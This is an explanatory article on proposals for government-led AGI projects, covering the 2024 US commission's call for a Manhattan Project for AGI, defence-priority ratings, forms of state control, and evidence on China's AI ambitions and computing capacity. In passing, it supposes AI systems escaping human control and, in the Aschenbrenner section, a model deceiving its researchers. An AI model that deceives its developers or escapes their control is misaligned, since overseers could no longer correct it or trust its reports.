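# Government-led AGI projects: proposals to win the race and proposals to control the technology

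## What it means for a government to lead an AGI project

In a government-led AGI project, one or more governments set the aim and pace of an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work. Since 2023, two groups that otherwise largely disagree have proposed such projects. One group fears above all that a rival state will reach AGI first, and wants a national crash programme, in practice an American one aimed at beating China. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended such a programme. The other group fears that AI will escape human control, or that companies will build it too fast to make it safe, and wants several states to found a joint laboratory. Both groups want governments to lead, but that does not settle whether the state would own the laboratory or whether others could keep building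 AGI.

### The technology and the companies that build it

Definitions of AGI differ in how much a system must be able to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 participants discussed at a conference in May 2026, defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, requires a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks, at every level of expertise, more cheaply than people can. A government project with a mandate to reach AGI could declare success much earlier under the Singapore definition than under Forethought's, and a law against building AGI elsewhere would cover more systems. Forethought's proposed project would continue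 past AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level.

Present-day AI models are programs that learn from data. What they learn is stored in the model weights, a very long list of numbers that determines the model's output for a given input. During a training run, which often takes months, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage, in which the model learns patterns from large amounts of data, and post-training, which refines its abilities and behaviour. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that companies may need government help to protect their weights from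 a determined state. This is one of the more practical reasons to involve governments.

Training an AI model takes computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the figure at about 2 × 10²¹ operations for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, ten thousand times as many. Writing in 2024, he thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. A single run of that size would need tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. Frontier developers are the few organisations that can afford the largest training runs of their day.

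Belfield sees an opportunity for governments here. Data centres of that size are hard to hide, and the chips come from very few suppliers, so a state can find out who is training which models. He acknowledges that his case would weaken if better algorithms, or methods for spreading one training run over many sites, let people train frontier models without such concentrations of hardware.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It is unclear how hard this will be for systems more capable than people. The AI company Anthropic, quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, says it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible.

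In late 2026 private companies build the most advanced models, and the leading companies are American. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while in China dozens of companies, including the food-delivery business Meituan, produce competitive models. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models. The best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the level an Anthropic model had reached 93 days before. Raschka notes that companies may have reached that level earlier with private models, so the 93 days measure only the gap between published models.

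Bostrom (2025) wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no national government or international organisation was publicly known to operate a frontier AI project. A government that wants to lead therefore has to hire, buy, direct or shut out the companies already developing frontier AI.

### Hiring, owning, directing, forbidding

The United States gets most of its advanced weapons by hiring private companies. Bostrom points out that the American government typically holds no shares in firms such as Lockheed Martin or Boeing, but controls them more closely than it does most businesses. It is their main customer, it grants or refuses their employees' security clearances, and it posts its own staff in their plants. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can also require a company to accept government orders for national defence and fill them before others.

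Under government ownership, the state holds the laboratory, including its computers and model weights, and employs the researchers. This is what nationalization usually means.

Directing leaves the companies in private hands and puts them under a regulator. In Belfield's account of how such a regime might grow, companies would at first notify the government before a frontier training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval in advance, as operators already do for rocket launches. The regulator could also decide whether the finished model may be deployed.

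A legislature could pass a statute forbidding everyone except the chosen project from developing AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a less overt route that may already exist in American law. The Defense Production Act also lets the president control the distribution of materials and facilities essential to defence, so a government project might take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, even if no company changed ownership. She adds that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

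A newspaper could report any of these four things as the government taking charge of AI, but they are very different. Suppose an invented country, Arden, has three private AI labs, and the best is called Birch. Arden's defence ministry could pay Birch to train a model to its specification. Birch would keep its shareholders and need nobody's permission, and the other two labs would go on as before. The ministry could instead buy Birch outright and make its researchers civil servants, while the other two labs still trained whatever they liked. Or parliament could require all three labs to get a permit before any large training run. The state would then spend nothing on building AI and own none of it, and all three labs would stay in business. Finally, parliament could outlaw large training runs everywhere except at Birch, without giving Birch a contract, taking a stake in it or requiring it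 to get permits. Birch would then be a private monopoly that the state had created but did not direct.

Real proposals combine different forms of government control. In Forethought's 2026 plan, member states ban frontier training outside a joint project and hire one or more companies to do the work inside it, without nationalizing any lab. Bostrom considers a version in which the United States licenses a single firm that investors around the world continue to own. Hastings-Woodhouse studies a single project under the government's direct control, which she places at the extreme end of a spectrum. Such a spectrum can mislead, because some arrangements can't be ranked on a single scale. For example, a state that owns one of five labs has gone further in ownership, while a state that owns none but has closed four of the five has gone further in restricting private labs.

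A project is government-led when the government decides what it is for and how fast it goes. None of the four is enough on its own. A ministry that buys AI software does not lead a project by doing so, and a regulator that rejects dangerous training runs limits the pace but leaves the aim to the company. A private firm's project is government-led if the firm works to the government's goals and timetable, while a state-owned institute's project is not if its scientists choose their own direction.

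### One project or several

Centralization means reducing the number of projects that train the most advanced models, at the extreme to one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), later clarified that they consider development centralized only when a single project does pre-training. Holding several labs to safety standards does not count. Neither does requiring a gatekeeper to approve each new training run, because several organizations would still have their own frontier models. Their main worry is that one project would have sole control of an enormously powerful technology, and a permit system would not give any project that control.

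So the only centralizing step in Arden is the ban on everyone but Birch. Many companies may still work downstream of a centralized project. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a design in which the single project does only pre-training and safety testing, and must share models close to its best with private companies, which adapt them and sell access.

Government involvement and centralization can also occur separately. Researchers at Forethought point out that a state can be deeply involved through defence contracts or public-private partnerships while several projects continue. The number of labs could also shrink without any government asking for it, because training runs get too expensive. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that cost alone would reduce the number to one. If revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of training it, a second company could enter, take half the market and still cover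 its costs.

The definition has a weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they work on an answer. The more this is true, the more a company could achieve with a model it received from the central project, without doing any pre-training itself. A monopoly on pre-training would then be a weaker guarantee that nobody else has a system as capable as the project's.

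It also matters whether "one project" means one for a group of countries or one for the whole world. Hadshar and Davidson ask about one Western project, which would leave China's labs in place. Limiting the whole world to one project would be a much larger undertaking.

### Three precedents

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In AI debates, the name stands for a fast project commanded by a single state with very little outside scrutiny. Bostrom notes that even Harry Truman, then vice president, did not know of the project until Franklin Roosevelt died.

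CERN is the European physics laboratory that built and operates the Large Hadron Collider. Its member states fund and govern it together, and its purpose is scientific.

The United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Its members put in capital and earned a return, and at first the United States held most of the votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat as a neglected alternative to the other two, on the grounds that people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, and less for war or science.

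Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, call the comparison with the Manhattan Project too narrow and prefer the Apollo moon programme, which they describe as a whole-of-society initiative.

None of these structures would by itself stop anyone else from building AGI. Bostrom makes this point about the Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat models, and Intelsat's history supports this, since the Soviet Union set up a rival system called Intersputnik. A laboratory modeled on CERN would have a monopoly only if every capable state also signed a binding agreement to give up its own project and stop companies on its soil from building AGI. Someone who calls for a "CERN for AI" or a "Manhattan Project for AGI" may or may not have such a ban in mind.

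### Five questions to put to any proposal

Since the names settle so little, it is more useful to ask the same five questions of every proposal.

1. Who belongs? The members may be a single state, a set of allies or every country that will sign. Companies can take part too, as contractors or as shareholders, with or without a vote.

2. Who else may build? An exclusive project is one whose founding rules forbid anyone else to build AI above a stated level. Proposals for an international project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Such a ban may bind only the members' own companies, or the members may use trade and the supply of chips to press outsiders into line.

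3. Who sets the pace? Somebody decides when to start the next, larger training run and how long to spend on safety work first. Hastings-Woodhouse urges the leaders of any American project to keep the option of abandoning speed, should the evidence show that they cannot build AGI quickly and safely. Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought suspect that a government which founded its project to beat China would find that option politically hard to use.

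4. Who can stop it? The power to halt a project is a stronger check when somebody other than its managers holds it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts to which Congress would give legal authority over new training runs. Bostrom mentions a technical device for international use, in which data centres keep running only as long as enough countries go on sending them a signed message.

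5. Who gets the benefits? These include the profits, access to the systems, and whatever military advantage they bring. Bostrom calculates that a project under purely American ownership would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts such a project at about 0.96, even if all Americans had equal stakes in it. His own proposal, a company whose shares anyone in the world may buy, does somewhat better by his estimate, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, roughly as unequal as share ownership is today.

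## The American proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked the US Congress to create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Congress created the 12-member advisory commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects American security, and congressional leaders choose its members. The commission cannot start such a programme itself, and its influence depends on lawmakers taking up its ideas, which they sometimes do. In the ChinaTalk podcast interview *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Michael Kuiken traced the BIOSECURE Act, a bill on Chinese biotechnology that had not yet passed, to the commission. Another commissioner, Leland Miller, said in the same interview that Congress matters because administrations change and a policy meant to last needs legislation.

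### What the commissioners asked for

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners marked as the most important. The first of these is the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI, whose purpose would be "racing to and acquiring" the technology. The commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, to hire leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders.

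The length of the contracts matters because American agencies depend mostly on money that Congress grants one year at a time. A company that has to build a data centre, and perhaps a power plant, before it can train anything would be risking a large investment on the next year's budget. Multiyear authority lets an agency commit to several years of purchases in one contract, and the agency typically owes the company a cancellation payment if Congress later withholds the money.

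The commissioners define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are two different standards. A system that matched an ordinary professional in every field would meet only the first. The second, which requires beating the best physicist at physics and the best lawyer at law, is close to what other writers call superintelligence. The definition would therefore give an agency little help in deciding whether its contractors had delivered or whether the race was over.

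All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report. The vote covered the whole document, including sections on unsafe toys and Chinese influence in the Middle East, so it is weak evidence of how strongly any member felt about AGI. But no member objected enough to vote against the report, and the members agreed on which ten recommendations mattered most.

### What a DX rating does to an order book

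The Commerce Department administers the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which turns the president's priority power under the Defense Production Act into rules for suppliers. Most military purchases have a DO rating, which puts them ahead of ordinary commercial orders. A DX rating puts an order ahead of DO orders as well, and the Defense Department reserves it for the few programmes it considers most urgent.

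Halden, a hypothetical American manufacturer, can build 100 power transformers a month. It has promised 60 of June's transformers to a firm building a data centre for a private AI lab and 10 to a hospital chain, both as ordinary commercial orders. It has promised the other 30 to an air base under a DO rating. In May, a contractor for the AGI programme sends Halden a DX order for 50 more, due in June.

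Halden generally has to accept these orders. It may refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular prices and terms, and it must refuse a delivery date that would make it late on an earlier DX order, though it then offers the earliest date it can meet. Otherwise it builds the programme's 50 transformers first and the air base's 30 next. That leaves 20 for customers who were expecting 70, and Halden decides how to divide them. If the contractor had ordered 90, the air base would have received only 10.

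Halden can't charge the programme more than it would charge a commercial customer for a comparable order. If the data-centre firm sues over the delay, Halden can defend itself under the Defense Production Act because it was obeying a rated order. Halden must also pass the DX rating on to its suppliers when it buys steel and copper for the 50 transformers. They rearrange their order books in turn, so a single contract can change priorities throughout the supply chain.

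A DX rating determines whose orders are filled first, but it does not itself increase supply. It therefore helps an AI developer mainly when chips, memory or electrical equipment are scarce. It also works best when few buyers have it. The commissioners asked for a rating on the items of an entire industry, and if five AI companies all held contracts under the programme, all five could send DX orders for the same chips. The supplier would have to put those five ahead of everybody else, but the rating would not help it choose among them. A large enough programme could leave other labs short of hardware, though how far the government may lawfully go in that direction is disputed. Even then, the DX rating would not forbid those labs to train models.

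### Contracts without a laboratory

Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, explained the proposal to the news site Axios in February 2025. Kuiken said the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were also contracts with industry. He said the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

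He is right that companies did much of the work on the bomb. DuPont, for instance, built the reactors that made the plutonium. But the Army owned the plants, chose the sites and decided what the work was for, and DuPont could not sell plutonium to other customers. The 2024 recommendation includes none of these arrangements. The commissioners named no budget, laboratory or director, and they did not ask for a ban on private AGI development. They were more specific a year later in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025), which calls for a government-owned, contractor-operated drone factory and sets out what it should make and how soon the military should be able to use it.

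The proposal is much less centralized than its name suggests. If Congress followed the text exactly, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could each win a contract and keep competing, with the same shareholders and customers as before. Whether the government would lead the project depends on contracts that nobody has written. An agency might only buy access to finished models, or it might pay companies to make progress towards AGI on a fixed schedule.

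The commissioners also did not specify who could stop the programme. Congress could cut off its funds, and an agency could presumably cancel a contract, but the commissioners assigned nobody to judge whether the next training run would be safe or when the programme should slow down.

### The argument for racing

The case for the programme rests on several claims, and a reader could accept some of them and reject others.

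The commission and its members argue that AGI is coming and that it matters who has it first. Kuiken told Axios that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. USCC's chapter on emerging technologies argues more broadly that the country that secures a lead in key technologies, above all those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power and benefit economically far into the century. This reasoning would apply more strongly to AGI than to a technology like batteries. A country that is second to develop a good battery can buy or copy the first one. But if AGI can do the work of scientists and engineers, the country that has it can use it to build better AI, and a lead of a few months, which would usually shrink, may grow.

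Supporters also argue that China could reach AGI without warning. Kuiken said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that they would be surprised, at any time, by how advanced China was. He did not want to rely on the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. Two months after the commission published its report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. Schriver called the timing helpful, as the new administration was considering tighter export controls. R1 shows that outsiders can misjudge how close a Chinese lab is, although DeepSeek chose to reveal its progress by publishing the model.

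The last claim is that a national programme would get the United States to AGI sooner than its companies would on their own. The commissioners say little to support it, and it is the hardest to defend, because American companies do not obviously need government money to move quickly. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by one of the commission's own policy analysts, cites estimates that four American technology companies made at least $350 billion of AI-related capital investment in 2025. The figure for China's main cloud providers was under $40 billion, although another estimate put Chinese spending as high as $98 billion. The largest American training run that year for which Luong found public figures, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computing as the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

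A government could still help AI companies by speeding up permits for power lines, prioritising their hardware orders, protecting their secrets from foreign spies, and perhaps persuading rivals to pool computers that are now split among competing training runs. It could also slow them down with security clearances and procurement rules. Which effect would be larger can't be judged yet, because it depends on how the programme is managed and no such programme exists.

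The argument is at its most persuasive as a case for insurance. China does not have to be ahead, or even likely to win. It is enough that China might win, that the United States could not recover from losing, and that a programme would make this less likely at a price the country can afford. Let *p* be the chance that China reaches AGI first without the programme, and *q* the chance with it. Let *L* be the loss to the United States if China is first, and *C* the cost of the programme. On these terms the programme is worth having if

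(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

If *L* is enormous, even a small difference between *p* and *q* justifies a great deal of spending. This is why race advocates aren't much troubled to hear that China is probably behind.

The inequality leaves out the possibility that nobody controls the winning AGI. When Axios asked Kuiken about this directly, he replied that he would rather the US government had the capability, and "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He added that there were definitely risks along the way and that people would have to confront them. Most of his reply is about which government should have AGI, which matters far less if the system does not do what that government wants.

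To include that danger, let *r* be the amount by which the programme raises the chance of losing control, and *D* the loss if that happens. The programme is then worth having only if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C* + *r* × *D*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the programme cuts China's chance of being first from 20 to 15 per cent, and that losing control would be ten times as bad as losing the race. If the extra haste raises the chance of losing control by only half a percentage point, the gain and the added danger are both worth 0.05*L*, so they cancel out even before the programme's cost is counted. People who differ about *r* and *D* can therefore agree about everything Kuiken said about China and still reach opposite conclusions. The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, but critics argue that a declared American race would make China speed up its own work.

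Schriver answered a question about regulation in the same spirit as Kuiken. He thought the administration was not "completely allergic" to rules, and said he would worry more about America being complacent while China surged ahead.

### Aschenbrenner's safety case for a government project

On loss of control, race advocates reply that *r* might be negative, meaning that a government project could be safer than leaving AGI to companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the alignment of very capable systems at OpenAI, made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, five months before the commission reported. In the essays he both predicts such a project and defends it.

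Aschenbrenner based his forecast on trends in AI development. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about threefold a year, and improvements in algorithms had been adding roughly as much again. Companies were also finding ways to turn chatbots into agents that could use a computer and work on a task for a long time. He extrapolated these trends and concluded that AI able to do the job of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027. Companies could then run a vast number of copies of it to work on better AI, and might fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He expected the resulting superintelligence to be decisive in war.

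He did not believe that the American government would leave the technology to start-ups once it understood what they were building. He predicted a government AGI project of some kind by 2027 or 2028. He did not think the state would have to nationalize the labs. A relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin might be enough, or the labs and cloud companies might merge their efforts more or less voluntarily in a joint venture. Either way, he expected the core researchers to end up in a secure facility, with the national security state in charge. This arrangement is considerably more centralized than anything in the commission's text.

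Aschenbrenner, who describes himself as generally in favour of private enterprise, both predicted this outcome and defended it. One reason was that he thought the leading labs protected their secrets so badly that they were in effect handing them to China, and that only the government could teach them to withstand a determined foreign intelligence service. Another was that he thought a superintelligence would be a weapon of the highest importance, and he preferred to have it controlled by a president and generals, under a legal chain of command and constitutional checks, than by the private judgment of a chief executive.

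Aschenbrenner's argument about alignment depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose AI begins to improve itself quickly, and the researchers see signs that their newest model is deceiving them. If their rival is two months behind, they could lose the race by stopping to investigate, but if the rival is two years behind, they can stop for six months and still be first. A project that guards its secrets keeps more of its lead, and so has more time for safety work. Aschenbrenner also hoped that a clear lead would let the United States offer China a share in the benefits of AI in return for not building dangerous systems.

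This argument is better than Kuiken's because it addresses the danger he was asked about. But it works only if the lead is long and the people who hold it are willing to give some of it up. Raschka found a gap of about three months between published American and Chinese models, which leaves little to give up, and Hadshar and Davidson's doubt about willingness applies fully to a project founded to beat China. The security argument depends less on these conditions, because model weights are worth protecting whether or not anyone is racing, though the government could help the companies protect them without setting up a single project.

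### What Washington did afterwards

The commission does not appear to have repeated its request. Its 2025 list has 28 recommendations, and none of the public ones is for an AGI programme. A secret annex contains one more detailed recommendation, on advanced technology competition with China, so the request could appear there.

On AI hardware, the 2025 commissioners focused on denying chips to China. They wanted devices that report where exported chips are, and a rule that foreign customers of concern may use certain powerful chips only by renting them through the cloud, where the supplier can check who the customers are. They applied the language of races and national goals to other technologies. USCC asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, with significant funding for quantum computers, and a similar goal for biotechnology before the end of the decade. Its reasoning about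 quantum computing is very close to Kuiken's about AGI. The commissioners presume that China is racing to build machines able to break present-day encryption, and that it is probably hiding its best work. They add that being first could have irreversible consequences.

By November 2026 Schriver had become the commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair, as the page for USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) shows. Either man was well placed to press for an AGI programme as the top recommendation if he still wanted one. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a news summary in Chinese, the new report has 30 recommendations. The AI recommendations it describes would require independent safety assessments before Americans use Chinese open-weight models for sensitive purposes, and would make companies that sell advanced AI chips to China certify that the sale takes no manufacturing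 capacity the United States needs. The summary doesn't mention an AGI programme, but a short article could have left one out.

The rule on chip sales, like the DX rating, is meant to keep scarce hardware from going to the wrong customer. But the DX rating would have put one American programme ahead of everyone, while the 2026 proposal puts American buyers ahead of Chinese ones and lets them decide what to build. The commissioners also have a reason to trust export controls. Stan (2026) reports in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* that they found a substantial shortage of computing power in China and attributed it largely to those controls. The week they published, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using Nvidia chips remotely in data centres abroad.

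The commission's picture of the contest seems to have changed too. Luong's March 2026 paper repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but describes a different Chinese strategy, in which China tries to win by getting factories, hospitals and government offices to adopt cheap open models. Their use produces data that improve the next model. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it because it has too few chips. In August 2026 Kuiken said that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Shanghai news site's retelling of a Reuters story. If this view of China is right, reaching AGI first would still matter, but a crash programme to train one powerful model would address only part of the competition.

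On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories in a single platform. Researchers will use the platform to train AI models for science and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of laboratory work. The fields listed in the order include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors.

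An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the mission depends on what Congress gives the department. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of related investments, including a shared computing and data service for scientists, a group of laboratories developing scientific AI models, and work on laboratory automation. The sum is about a thousandth of what Luong's four American companies invested that year. The department also signed agreements to cooperate with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

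The Genesis Mission is government-led, since officials choose its aims and deadlines. But it is a programme for using AI in science, and the order does not make AGI its goal or take any decision about frontier training away from the companies. Better scientific models may well help somebody build AGI, as faster chips do, but if such indirect help were enough, a large part of American research policy would count as an AGI project.

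Two other federal steps are closer to the commission's wording. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop uses of frontier AI for national security. Kuiken also had contracts with leading AI companies in mind, but these pay for applications and leave the companies to decide how to pursue AGI. In December 2025 Congress ordered the department, in its annual defence policy act, to form a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee will study AGI and its implications for the armed forces, but has no mandate to build it. Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would start its own project by 2027 or 2028, so he has not yet been proved wrong.

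## Whether a national project causes the race it is meant to win

The case for a crash programme assumes that China is trying to reach AGI first, or soon will be, whatever the United States does. If China is not trying, an American programme might prompt it to start. In the earlier calculation, *p* was China's chance of being first without the programme and *q* its chance with it, and the programme could be worthwhile only if *q* was smaller than *p*. Suppose again that *p* is 20 per cent, and that the programme would cut China's chance to 15 per cent if China did not respond. If China responds with a crash programme of its own that adds six points, *q* is 21 per cent, and the American programme has made a Chinese win slightly more likely.

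### What the commissioners knew about China

In November 2024, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, went through the 793 pages and 344 endnotes of the commission's new report looking for evidence of this. He found none, and only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

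China's government did announce in a 2017 plan that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Lovely compared the plan's target for the Chinese AI industry, about $190 billion in today's money, with a forecast of $827 billion for the world market in 2030. He considered the target normal industrial policy, since a government that expected machines to take over all cognitive work would presumably aim for more than a quarter of an ordinary technology market. He also pointed out that the commissioners had written about "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and had described OpenAI, a company, as a model.

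Readers raised two objections. One was that people can get product names wrong and still be right that AGI would be enormously important. That is true, but the mistakes are some evidence that the commissioners did not examine the subject carefully. The other was that a plan from 2017 reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. Lovely replied that the commission had every reason to look for proof of a Chinese race, and that its failure to produce any was evidence against one. This is fairly good evidence, though it would be stronger if the commissioners could publish everything they learn from intelligence agencies. Lovely did not claim to have shown that China wasn't racing.

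He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large build-up. Better intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

### What Beijing wants

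More recent evidence is less one-sided. In March 2026 China's legislature passed a five-year plan that commits to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* identifies this as the first explicit mention of AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium, which analyses Chinese policy, suggests that the planners wrote "explore" because they were not convinced that today's methods are the only route to AGI.

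The commitment takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Commenters on the post disagreed about what it means. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, may be closer to "general-purpose AI", which could describe software that is useful in many fields without matching people in all of them. But one commenter added that provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the priorities in a five-year plan, so even a vague clause can bring in public money. The planners used much stronger language about technology in general, promising "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

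Other observers share Luong's view that Chinese officials concentrate on getting people to use AI. The government's main AI policy, "AI+", promotes it in manufacturing, science and other sectors. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were running several AI races at once, including one to make models more efficient. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds that officials want to be able to monitor and steer domestic use. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between someone who believes China is racing to build AGI and a sceptic, quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to keep Americans calm. Ding's words alone can't show whether China is racing, but a government that secretly wanted AGI above all would have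 little reason to put so much political effort into AI for factories.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than its American counterpart. Thompson (2026) questioned a dozen specialists about Chinese policy for *How China Thinks About AI* and concluded that the old certainty that China was not pursuing AGI was weakening. He cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, at which Liang appeared devoted to building AGI. By November, the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

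*Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, goes further and describes AGI as a goal of the national government. The five-year plan gives that view some support. But a government can have AGI as a goal and pursue it slowly, and nobody has published evidence of a Chinese national race project with a budget and a deadline to build AGI before the Americans. On the public record, China resembles the United States, where several companies are trying to build AGI and the state helps them but has not taken charge.

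### The gap in computing power

China's data centres are easier to observe than its intentions. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Working for the research group Epoch AI, they bought satellite photographs and examined the cooling equipment on the buildings. They used the type, size and number of the units to calculate how much heat the equipment could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers inside could use. Four buildings could support computers drawing up to 286 megawatts. Blurred fans and a plume of vapour suggested that machines were running, though one of the four had not yet started up.

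Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled the racks. They estimated that there were about 113,000 working chips, with as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, an American chip from 2022. The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range is about 12 per cent. In a broad search of China's main data-centre regions, they found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

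One site could be unrepresentative, but chip output shows a similar gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor and which Chinese factories cannot yet make in quantity. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

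These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap between the two countries, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies have obtained Nvidia chips or rented them abroad. China is also building quickly. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a project that would roughly equal the working part of Horinger if, as Epoch AI estimates, each of its chips does about half the work of an H100. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that another company opened a campus in the same region in August 2026, with a planned total capacity of two gigawatts. That figure measures planned electricity, however, and China's shortage is of chips.

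Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in hardware would suggest. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept far more and better chips. Raschka still measured a gap in December 2026, but it was only about three months. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, one of the specialists Thompson interviewed, thinks the Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, who let American companies deal with the hard problems of alignment and security and then build on their work.

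If he is right, an American crash programme would help Chinese labs advance too, unless it kept its methods secret. This supports the case for the security Aschenbrenner wanted, and gives reason to doubt that extra speed alone would lengthen the American lead.

### If American intelligence is behind

Race advocates can accept all this and still want a programme, because American analysts may be wrong about China, as Kuiken warned. CSET concluded from DeepSeek's sudden success that the United States and its allies had no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI. American Affairs, a policy journal, blames complacency, since many American observers believed, against the available evidence, that Chinese companies could only copy. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless suppliers must identify their customers.

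The argument is stronger for some kinds of surprise than for others. A Chinese lab could discover a better training method in an ordinary office without satellites detecting it, but it could hardly hide a data centre the size of Colossus 2. A small private research group spotted the cooling towers at Horinger in photographs, and intelligence agencies presumably have better pictures. A hidden Chinese lead would therefore probably have to come from ideas that make up for a large shortage of chips. R1 is a reason not to rule that out.

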